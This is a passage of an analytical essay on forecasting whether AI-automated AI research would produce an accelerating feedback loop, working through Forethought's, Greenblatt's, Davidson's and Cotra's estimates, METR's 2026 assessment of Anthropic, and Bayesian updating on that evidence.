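The estimates come out near one half because the median is close to 1 and the range around it is wide. More uncertainty moves the probability towards 50%, so a forecaster who trusts the data less should give odds closer to even.

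With Forethought's range for r, a factor of 3 either way, the disputed adjustments to r change the probability substantially. Changing how capability gains are valued moves the median r to 1.0 or 1.5, and so the probability to 50% or 68%. Starting from the chess estimate lowers the probability to 34%. In earlier work, Davidson's own estimate for software alone moved similarly, rising from 50% to 85% when he accounted for capability gains and then falling to 65%.

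More confident forecasts would need much stronger evidence. The median would have to fall to about 0.4 for a probability of 10%, or rise to about 2.4 for a probability of 90%.

A forecaster can also reach 50% without thinking that r is near 1. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* lists an estimate for language models by Ho and Whitfill, who put r at 1.89 with a range of 1.07 to 3.21. This whole range implies acceleration. But if computing power accounts for two-thirds of research output, the range for labour alone becomes 0.36 to 1.07, nearly all of which implies a slowdown. Someone who finds both treatments of computing power equally plausible ends up near 50%, even though she would be close to certain under either. Measuring the role of computing power would be more useful for changing her mind than estimating the growth rates more precisely.

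### Why three years of progress in one also gets about 60%

Forethought estimates about a 60% chance of acceleration and about a 60% chance of three years of progress in one year, but for different reasons. The second estimate depends heavily on how large the initial jump in speed is.

In the simulation, full automation means that 30 equally capable AIs, each thinking 30 times as fast, replace each human researcher. Forethought assumes that this immediately makes software progress 2 to 32 times as fast, with a median of 8 and an even spread on a logarithmic scale. There is little evidence for these figures. Five researchers guessed how much faster AI progress as a whole would be, and their average answer implied about a tenfold speed-up for software. When they estimated the sources of the speed-up separately, the average implied 28-fold. A simple economic model gave 15-fold. Forethought chose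 a lower median because earlier AI systems will probably have found some of the easy improvements.

Forethought also assumes that software has supplied half of recent AI progress. With chips fixed, three years of overall progress therefore takes six years' worth of software progress. If the pace jumped once and then stayed constant, the jump would have to be more than sixfold, which has a probability of

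ln(32/6) / ln(32/2) = 60%

For ten years of progress in one, the jump would have to be more than twentyfold, which has a probability of 17%.

These are almost the same as the simulation's results, 57% and 18%, although this calculation has no feedback loop. In the simulation, the draws in which progress accelerates roughly cancel those in which it slows down. The value of r still matters, since one well below 1 would lower both figures a lot. But someone who expects a small initial jump should reject the 60% even if they accept everything Forethought says about r. If the jump were between 2 and 8, a constant pace would give a probability of only 21%.

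Forethought also tried two other versions of the model. The first adds the time needed to retrain AI systems, and gives a 57% probability of three years' progress in one year and a 19% probability of ten years' progress. In the second, AI speeds up research gradually over five years, and the simulation starts earlier, when r has a median of 1.7 and software is further from its limits. The probability that r starts above 1 rises from 58% to 74%, and the probability of ten years' progress in one year rises to 32%, but the probability of three years' progress hardly changes, at 59%.

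### Greenblatt's calculation and its correction

Greenblatt estimated the returns to research directly from language models. He estimated that algorithmic efficiency was growing by a factor of 3 to 4 a year, and used 3.5. The computing power available for research was growing about fourfold. Labour, adjusted for quality, was roughly doubling, which he counted as equivalent to the same staff working 1.6 times as fast after allowing for duplicated work.

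He then guessed that researchers with a tenth of the computing power would work about 2.5 times more slowly. That implies

research output ∝ compute^0.4 × labour^0.6

since 10^0.4 is about 2.5. In a year, research output would therefore grow by a factor of 4^0.4 × 1.6^0.6, or about 2.3. Efficiency grew by 3.5, which is 1.52 times as much. Greenblatt concluded that doubling labour would multiply algorithmic improvement by 1.52 × 2^0.6, or about 2.3. Because this is more than 2, the loop appeared to accelerate.

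The calculation is mistaken because the ratio of 1.52 depends on the length of the period. Over six months, efficiency would have grown by a factor of 1.87 and research output by a factor of 1.52, giving a ratio of 1.23. The final answer would have been about 1.87, which is less than 2, so the same data would have implied a slowdown just because Greenblatt had measured growth over half a year instead of a whole one.

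A commenter corrected this by comparing growth rates, which don't depend on the period in the same way:

λ/β = ln 3.5 / (0.4 × ln 4 + 0.6 × ln 1.6) ≈ 1.5

This is the return when labour and computing power both grow. If the supply of chips is fixed, only labour grows, so the return is 0.6 × 1.5, or about 0.9. Greenblatt agreed that he had made an error. If efficiency grows fourfold a year instead of 3.5-fold, the return is 0.99, almost exactly at the threshold.

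The calculation so far assumes that doubling efficiency doubles the amount of AI labour. Greenblatt had guessed that it slightly more than doubles it. Davidson argued for the factor of 2 that Forethought uses for gains in capability, which would make one doubling of efficiency worth about two doublings of labour and double the return to about 1.8. Greenblatt found this persuasive and said he might now put the probability at about 60%.

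The full doubling is probably too high, because Davidson was counting parallel copies, while Greenblatt's measure of labour already adjusts for duplicated work by raising the number of workers to the power 0.7. Two doublings of parallel labour equal only 1.4 doublings in Greenblatt's units, which gives a return of about 1.3.

The answer depends at least as much on how badly researchers would do with less computing power. Forethought mentions interviews in which AI researchers thought that a tenth of the compute would make their progress 40% slower, or about 1.7 times. The table repeats the corrected calculation for different guesses:

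| Slowdown with a tenth of the compute | Return if labour grows in line with efficiency | If each doubling of efficiency is worth 1.4 doublings of labour | If it is worth 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.7 times | 1.4 | 2.0 | 2.9 |
| 2.5 times | 0.9 | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| 3 times | 0.7 | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| 4 times | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1.0 |

All these inputs are plausible, and they give results ranging from a clear slowdown to a fast explosion. Greenblatt's probability changed much less than his calculation did. It was 50% when the calculation seemed to favour acceleration, and it rose slightly after a correction against acceleration and an argument for it. The 50% was a judgement based on many considerations, of which the calculation was only one.

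### Adding feedback loops together

Forethought gets its 75% and 90% by combining loops. It gives the chip technology loop about a 65% chance of producing acceleration by itself, and the chip production loop about 80%. When several loops run at once, Forethought adds their r values, and progress accelerates if the total is above 1. Two loops that would each slow down alone with an r of 0.6 would therefore accelerate together, because their total is 1.2.

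If the software and chip technology loops were independent, the chance that at least one would accelerate by itself would be 1 − 0.5 × 0.35 = 82.5%. If they were perfectly linked, so that software could never succeed where chip technology failed, the chance would be 65%. Forethought's estimate of 75% lies in between. Forethought expects the loops to be linked because some problems would weaken all of them, for example if more intelligence doesn't help much with research.

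The 65% estimate for chip technology also shows the risk of deriving too much from r. Forethought puts r for this loop at about 4, and still comfortably above 1 after allowing for experts who think current chip technology is approaching its limits. A median of 4 would give a probability of 65% only if the range for r extended a factor of 100 either way. Forethought must therefore be allowing for the possibility that the whole model is wrong. It presumably does the same for software, but the effect is hard to see there because the estimate is already near 50%.

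### A worked example with several bottlenecks

Suppose a forecaster wants to estimate the probability that the software loop accelerates when AI first takes over all the research, with chips fixed and nobody slowing it down on purpose. She starts with the returns researchers get while their computing power is growing, including gains in capability, then multiplies by a factor for each bottleneck. She thinks the true value of each number has about a two-thirds chance of falling within the stated margin of error.

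| Input | Best guess | Margin of error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Returns while computing power grows | 4 | factor of 1.7 |
| Chips for experiments stop growing | × 0.6 | factor of 1.5 |
| Training runs stop getting larger | × 0.7 | factor of 1.3 |
| Purchases of outside data stop growing | × 0.9 | factor of 1.15 |
| People have used up the easy ideas | × 0.7 | factor of 1.25 |
| Combined r | 1.06 | factor of 2.15 |

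The best guesses multiply to 1.06. She combines the margins by squaring their logarithms, adding the squares, taking the square root and converting back, which gives a factor of about 2.15. If the logarithm of r follows a normal curve, the probability that r exceeds 1 is 53%.

This method accounts for the combined effect of small bottlenecks. If r is 1.6, a bottleneck that lowers returns by 20% reduces it to 1.28, and the loop still accelerates. Three such bottlenecks reduce r to 0.82, which stops the acceleration. A forecaster who considered each bottleneck separately would correctly conclude that none could stop the acceleration alone, but would miss that all three together do.

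### Four ways to get it wrong

If the forecaster multiplied by 0.6 a second time, she would count the compute penalty twice, and her r would fall to 0.63 and her probability to about 28%. People make this mistake when they subtract something for scarce computing power from Forethought's 50% or 60%, because Forethought's r of 1.2 already includes a reduction for it. So does Greenblatt's corrected 0.9. Neither figure includes the further decline in returns that would follow if ρ were below 0, so a forecaster can fairly subtract for that. Tadepalli's 49% includes no penalty for experimental compute, so it needs the whole correction.

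Suppose a forecaster gives the loop a 65% chance of getting past the limits on experiments, 80% for algorithms that need large scale, 85% for data and 75% for tasks that AI can't do. Multiplying these gives 33%, but that treats the obstacles as independent when they have causes in common. If AI can learn a lot from small experiments, it will probably need fewer large training runs and less data too.

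She might give a 60% chance that small experiments are very informative. If they are, her probabilities of getting past the four obstacles are 90%, 95%, 90% and 85%, which multiply to 65%. If they aren't, the probabilities are about 28%, 58%, 78% and 60%, which multiply to 7%. Her overall probability for each obstacle is unchanged, but her probability of getting past all four is now 0.6 × 65% + 0.4 × 7%, or about 42%.

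Correlations between inputs can matter much less when the estimate is near the threshold. In Tadepalli's simulation, the efficiency condition holds in 56% of draws and the capability condition in 85%. Both would hold in 48% of draws if they were independent. They actually both hold in 49%, because both are easier to meet when research effort grows slowly. In the worked example, perfectly correlating the penalties for experiments and for the size of training runs leaves the probability of acceleration almost unchanged, at about 52%. But it raises the probability that r exceeds 3 from 9% to 12%, so the correlation matters more when the concern is a very fast explosion.

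The figures near one half are probabilities of different events, so their average isn't the probability of any particular event. Even specialists can confuse these events. When Davidson told Greenblatt to raise his probability, this confused another reader, who thought Davidson's probability was the lower of the two. Davidson explained that he had meant only the probability that r would be above 1 when AI first automated all the research, whereas Greenblatt had meant the probability of a gain of more than 500-fold. It would also be a mistake to multiply METR's 20% by the chance that AI automates research before 2029, because METR's forecasters had already taken that chance into account.

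A 50% chance of acceleration can reflect either ignorance or good evidence about r. A forecaster who knew nothing about r might spread her probability evenly on a logarithmic scale from 0.1 to 10, and she would get 50%. A forecaster with good evidence that r lies between 0.5 and 2 would also get 50%. But the first would give a 26% chance that r is above 3, where a loop explodes within months, and the second would give no chance. The evidence has narrowed the range of possible values, even though the probability of acceleration is about what it would be without any evidence.

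The difference between 49% and 57% isn't meaningful. Forethought says readers should take at most one significant figure of its results seriously. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* warns that the data are too noisy to support a precise probability, even for someone who takes its model literally.

### The case against using the numbers at all

A sceptic could argue that even one significant figure is too precise, because most of the inputs are guesses. Forethought itself uses the phrase "garbage in, garbage out". Its simulation assumes that progress follows smooth trends, and it leaves out the possibilities that current methods stop working soon after automation or that AI discovers something radically better. A percentage can make such an estimate look like a measurement, especially when others quote it without its conditions, as happened with "40–60%".

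The estimates also share much of their evidence, so their agreement is weak confirmation. Davidson worked on most of the Forethought figures. Forethought relies heavily on Epoch AI's estimates of r, and Greenblatt revised his view after a discussion with Davidson. Tadepalli uses different data for efficiency but nearly the same growth equation, and thanks Davidson for feedback. If that equation is the wrong model of AI research, all of these estimates could be wrong.

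The AI Futures Project accepts that many of its model's inputs are intuitive guesses but argues that modelling is still worthwhile. People will form a view about the feedback loop whether or not they write it down. A model shows which assumptions produce that view, and anyone who disagrees can change an input and see what happens. The AI Futures Project also thinks that extrapolating measured trends has a better record than intuition alone. Its forecasters then adjust the model's output using their own judgment. Eli Lifland, for example, raised the model's 43% probability of superintelligence within three years of automated coding to 60%, partly because the model leaves out AI's contribution to designing and making chips.

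The project's experience supports both sides. By the end of 2025, changes to its model had moved its median date for fully automated coding back by roughly three to five years, more than new evidence had. This shows how much a forecast can depend on the model's design. But the project could find and correct the problem only because it had written down its assumptions, just as the commenter could find Greenblatt's error because Greenblatt had published his working.

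The estimates seem useful for comparing assumptions. They are good evidence against confidence in either direction, since only fairly extreme inputs give a probability below 10% or above 90%. But they give little reason to prefer 50% to, say, 35% or 65%. Anyone whose decision depends on that difference would do better to identify the input behind it, usually the role of computing power or the value of more capable AI, and look for data on that.

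## What the speed-up of 2025 and 2026 adds

AI companies published more about their own research in 2026 than before, and progress sped up markedly, at least at Anthropic. A forecaster who starts near 50% should raise her probability of a strong feedback loop only to the extent that a strong loop makes this speed-up more likely than a weak one does. Progress can speed up for other reasons, and a loop that works while companies keep buying chips might still slow down if the supply were fixed.

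### How strong the loop was in mid-2026

Cunningham and colleagues used the data available by mid-2026 for a rough estimate of the loop's strength. In the two loops of their model, better software changes how hard the next improvement is to find and makes AI more capable of finding it. Together the loops produce acceleration if

returns to research × extra research effort per point of capability × points of capability per unit of efficiency > 1

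They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. Doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the ECI. They set the returns to research at 1, because efficiency and research effort had each been roughly tripling every year. For the loop to accelerate, 4.5 extra points must therefore at least double research effort, or add about 15% more research effort per point.

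They found a smaller gain. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. In a later survey, Anthropic's engineers said that AI made them four times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think this is too high, but even a fourfold gain is only 9% per point, a little under 60% of what the loop needs. To reach the threshold over those 16 points, research would have had to become nearly twelve times as productive.

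This result depends on efficiency tripling each year. Cunningham and colleagues list another estimate, of tenfold annual growth for the whole process of building a model. Growth that fast would raise the returns to research to about 2.1 and lower the required gain to about 7% per point, so a 9% gain would be enough. They also expect the gain per point to rise, since the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

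Bottlenecks weaken particular links in this calculation. If research runs short of human judgement, experimental compute or chips to run AI researchers, each point of capability adds less research effort. If there is too little data or compute for training, better algorithms add fewer points of capability.

Cunningham and colleagues suggest a way to measure the first of these links. Older data imply that one ECI point is equivalent to having 15–30% more AI researchers. They multiply this by the share of research spending that goes on running AI researchers to get the effect on total research effort. For one point to raise total effort by 15%, that share would have to be at least half. No company publishes the share, but OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months, so the link was probably getting stronger.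 Because that share can't exceed 100%, it must have started at 1% or less, and this source of growth is temporary.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) looked at whether the loop had begun to affect Anthropic's progress. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about 2.5 full-time staff inside the company between 12 August and 29 October, and they interviewed about fifteen employees. They saw data on training compute, staffing and AI use, and benchmark scores for unreleased models. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that they did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or to the unreleased models themselves.

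METR compared progress since October 2025 with progress from March 2024 to October 2025, using Anthropic's internal version of the ECI. Bot Mutiny gives these results:

| Analysis | Pace relative to the earlier period |
| --- | --- |
| Main estimate | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other reasonable ways to analyse the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

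Overall, METR judges that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though it would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. It suggests that the lower figure of 1.4 may arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, which on the simplest reading means that AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old one. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration, but thinks that factors other than AI contributed in late 2025. It found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

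Readers can't check most of the reasoning behind these judgements. METR states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, to remove information that could help competitors. The redactions cover METR's reasons for crediting AI and its analysis of several bottlenecks, the two findings that matter most for the feedback loop. METR also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. I would still give METR's judgement real weight, because it was free to disclose when a conclusion depended on redacted material, and it did so.

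The result surprised some well-informed people. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

### A jump, or a faster pace

A sceptic can read the same data as one large jump. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* calculates that the rise in ECI from Claude Opus 4.6 to Claude Mythos Preview, two months later, was equivalent to 2.86 doublings of METR's time horizon, which would take the horizon from about 12 hours to 87. If a company makes one unusually good model and then improves at its old rate, a line fitted through the whole period will still be steeper.

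Mowshowitz grants that someone who looked only at public models could defend this reading, but argues that the unreleased models in METR's data rule it out. In *dprkay's Shortform*, a sceptical post on the forum LessWrong, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart and found that the data fit a jump at Mythos followed by progress at 1.63 times the earlier rate. So a jump can explain some of the speed-up but probably not all of it.

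Even a sustained 1.9-times speed-up would be a single change of pace. In an accelerating loop, the pace would keep rising, and a year of data is too short to show whether that is happening.

A speed-up of this size has also happened before without much help from AI. Epoch AI found that the best ECI score began rising 90% faster in April 2024, around when companies turned to reinforcement learning and reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models. A new training method can therefore nearly double the pace of progress, whether or not AI helped to find it. METR's comparison period begins in March 2024, so the recent speed-up comes on top of the 2024 one.

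### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's published prediction errors also show a change in 2026. The errors are measured as log-perplexity, which *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Given the first three words, the model assigns some probability to "chocolate", and its error on that word is the negative logarithm of that probability. Log-perplexity is the average of these errors over every word or word fragment in a test text.

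*OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) reports that GPT-3.5 had an error of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and that a model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. These errors correspond to a rise in the typical probability that a model gave to the correct next fragment of text, from 37% to 40% and then to 47%.

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham found that these errors began falling roughly seven times faster in February 2026. The speed-up is so large partly because the earlier decline was so slow. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. OpenAI's models improved a great deal in those years, but through reasoning and other training that this measure leaves out. GPT-4.5, an unusually large model, had already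 reached about the same error as the later GPT-5.5. Some of the fall in 2026 could therefore come from renewed attention to pretraining.

The measurements have problems too. OpenAI changed how its models split text into fragments after GPT-4, and the published errors may not correct for this. The test set is small, and Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact. Raschka would like to see the errors plotted against training compute, which would help show how much of the fall came from larger runs. Without that plot, the data are better evidence that OpenAI's progress sped up than that AI caused the speed-up. According to overfeed.news, Pachocki thinks an avalanche of advances in pretraining could conceivably come as soon as 2027.

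Google DeepMind reported no such change in October 2026. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, the company's internal index of capabilities had kept rising at a steady rate, even though AI wrote most of its production code. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. Google DeepMind credited one model's above-trend score to more compute and organisational investment. But in an interview that The News International reported in November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's leaders, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains.

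Both statements could be true. Google DeepMind may have needed AI's help just to maintain its pace, as Naam suggests of AI companies in general. Or the gains may have come mainly after the period the October report covered.

### How much research labour AI supplies

The speed-up in research labour must be larger than the speed-up in capabilities. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much larger. (Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and has not seen the redacted material.)

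If better algorithms and larger training runs had contributed equally to the growth of effective compute, and only algorithms sped up, algorithmic progress would have to be three times as fast to double the overall growth rate, because (3 + 1)/2 = 2. Cotra uses a range of two to three times. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and experiments. If these matter equally and experiments grow at the same rate as before, making progress two to three times as fast takes four to nine times the labour, which is the square of the speed-up.

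Faster research also uses up easy ideas sooner, so researchers need more and more help to maintain the new pace. Cotra therefore guesses that the current gain is about tenfold, as if each researcher had ten days for every calendar day. Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about twelvefold.

Such reports deserve some suspicion. Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold gain earlier in the year, but Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* judged it very unlikely that AI was as useful as having every employee work four times as fast. Code output also suggests a gain, though less directly. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) calculates that if this code was as good and as concise as before, coding agents alone must have made researchers more than twice as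 productive, but others at METR disagree.

### Davidson's three links

In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) finds the assessment strong evidence that AI will soon do all of AI research and moderate evidence that progress will accelerate once it does. People often draw these two conclusions together.

For the second, he divides the loop into three links: more capable AI supplies more research labour, more labour produces more total research effort, and more effort produces more capable AI.

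His largest update is on the first link. Labour grew far more than he would have expected from about two years' worth of progress on the capabilities index. But a company can also get more AI labour by running its AI on more chips. Willison (2026) describes a chart from OpenAI in which the median researcher's daily spending on AI rose from almost nothing in February 2026 to roughly $600 by late August. If Anthropic's use grew in a similar way, some of the extra labour came from more chips rather than better models. A company with a fixed supply of chips could run its AI on more of them only by taking them from experiments or training.

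Davidson updates only slightly on the second link. Progress roughly doubled although training compute grew no faster than before, so extra labour can't be almost useless. But a moderate compute bottleneck, one that caps the pace at several times today's, would hardly have shown up yet. The production function from earlier, with equal weights on labour and compute, gives an idea of how weak the test is:

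| ρ | Research pace with 12 times the labour | Labour needed to triple the pace |
| --- | --- | --- |
| −1 | 1.8 times | impossible |
| −0.4 | 2.6 times | 22 times |
| −0.2 | 3.0 times | 12 times |
| 0 | 3.5 times | 9 times |

A threefold speed-up in algorithmic progress would rule out the first row, but it would not distinguish between the other three, because nobody knows the gain in labour to within a factor of two. Cotra's tenfold figure can't help distinguish them, because it is based on the assumption that the last row is correct.

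On the third link, Davidson thinks research effort may be a bit more productive than he had believed, because some of the speed-up seems to have come from progress getting easier. Anyone who doubts that AI supplied so much labour has reason to update more on this link, since something else in the loop must then have been stronger than expected, unless hiring or experimental compute grew much faster.

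He concludes that the evidence favours acceleration but "could still go either way". Even without acceleration, he expects automation to make progress much faster, which matters to a forecaster estimating the chance of three years' progress in one. Anthropic had already made nearly two years' progress in one before AI could do all of the research, so she should raise her estimate by more than someone forecasting only whether r exceeds 1.

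### How far to extrapolate

Cotra interprets the same assessment more dramatically. Better AI gives researchers more help, which lets them improve AI faster, and so on. If the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

The extrapolation shows how little time a strong loop would need, but it assumes the loop is strong. By Cotra's own account, labour must keep growing faster just to maintain the new pace. Progress compounds only if r exceeds 1. The assessment identified no bottleneck for the next year, which supports Cotra's view. But a strong loop could produce a lot of progress in that year, and a bottleneck that is invisible at twice the old pace might appear at five or ten times.

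The AI Futures Project sharply shortened its forecasts in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 2026. Everyone who worked on the update now thinks that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows progress a lot. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028. Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up one company's research.

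These forecasts combine the two conclusions that Davidson separates. Suppose a forecaster gives a 50% chance that AI will beat top experts before 2028, and a 75% chance that AI will replace researchers early enough for this to happen. If the first requires the second, she must give a 67% chance that progress will be fast enough once AI has replaced researchers. Someone else could reach the same 50% with a higher chance of early automation and less confidence in the loop. Davidson says he is less bullish than the AI Futures Project seems to be.

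### Why growing chips leave the question open

Anthropic's training compute kept growing, though no faster than before. The speed-up is therefore a poor test of what would happen with a fixed number of chips, because a growing number can speed up even a loop with r below 1.

Suppose r is 0.6, well below the threshold, and λ is 1. While humans do the research and research effort triples every year, software doubles about every 12.6 months. Then AI takes over all the research, and research effort becomes chips multiplied by software. If the stock of chips grows 3.3-fold a year, the growth rate of software settles at r/(1−r) = 1.5 times that of chips, and software doubles every 4.6 months.

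| | Humans do the research | AI does the research, chips growing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Software, annual growth rate | 0.66 | 1.79 |
| Training compute, annual growth rate | 1.19 | 1.19 |
| Effective compute, annual growth rate | 1.85 | 2.98 |

(These are continuous rates, and training compute is assumed to grow in line with chips.)

Effective compute now grows 1.6 times as fast as before, which is within METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8. But if the company stops adding chips, the next four doublings of software take about 6, 9, 15 and 24 months. Observers would have seen a large speed-up due to AI, without faster growth in compute or any sign of a bottleneck, even though the loop halts when the number of chips is fixed.

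The example exaggerates AI's present role, since people still did much of the work in 2026. But it does not include scale-dependent algorithms, which would make fixed chips a more severe limit. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme case in which capability is

C = min(A, T) × T

where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. Better algorithms help only as long as A is below T, so on fixed training compute capability can never exceed T², whatever AI researchers discover. While T keeps growing, nobody would notice the limit.

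A direct test would hold some of the compute fixed. A company could give one team the latest AI but only last year's compute for experiments and training, then see whether the team's progress still sped up. Even a year in which a chip shortage kept a whole company's compute flat would be more informative than another year like 2026.

### Updating from 50%

A forecaster can turn this into a probability with Bayes' rule. She states her starting estimate as odds that the loop is strong, meaning that it would accelerate on a fixed supply of chips once AI does all the research. She then multiplies those odds by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the evidence is if the loop is strong than if it is weak.

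At 50%, her odds are 1 to 1. Suppose that in early 2025 she would have given a strong loop a 30% chance of producing a speed-up like Anthropic's by late 2026, and a weak loop a 20% chance. The ratio is 1.5, so her new odds are 1.5 to 1, or 60%. If she would have given the weak loop only a 15% chance, the ratio is 2 and her new probability is 67%.

| Likelihood ratio | New probability | Increase in median r with the same effect | What could justify the ratio |
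| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 50% | none | A weak loop with growing chips would have looked the same |
| 1.5 | 60% | 25% | AI caused most of the speed-up, but moderate compute limits remain untested |
| 2 | 67% | 44% | The redacted evidence also gives good reason to expect no bottleneck soon |
| 3 | 75% | 73% | The speed-up continued when compute for experiments and training stopped growing |

(The third column assumes that r starts with a median of 1 and a range of a factor of 3 either way.)

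A ratio of about 1.5 seems reasonable on the public evidence. A higher ratio requires more trust in what METR saw but could not publish, or independent evidence from another company that AI was the cause. A ratio of 3 would be hard to defend, because the experiment that would justify it has not happened. The ratio could also fall below 1, since the assessment would be mild evidence against a strong loop if such a loop should have turned a twelvefold gain in labour into much more than a doubling of progress.

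The most likely mistake is to count the same evidence several times. Davidson, Cotra and the AI Futures Project all rely on METR's assessment, so their reactions are not new evidence. Someone who gave the assessment and each of the three reactions a ratio of 1.5 would get a combined ratio of about 5 and a probability of 84%. The OpenAI and Google DeepMind data are more independent. If they get ratios of 1.2 and 0.9, and METR's assessment is counted once, the combined ratio is 1.5 × 1.2 × 0.9 = 1.62, which gives 62%.

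A forecaster should also start from an estimate that does not already include the speed-up, such as Forethought's 50% from March 2025. If she formed her view in late 2026, after reading about AI's growing role in research, she may already have partly adjusted for it.

An unconditional forecast should rise more than a conditional one, because the evidence also suggests that full automation will come sooner. The hypothetical forecaster from the beginning gave a 70% chance that AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2030, and a 50% chance of acceleration on fixed chips if it does. If she raises the first to 85% and the second to 60%, her probability that both happen rises from 35% to 51%.
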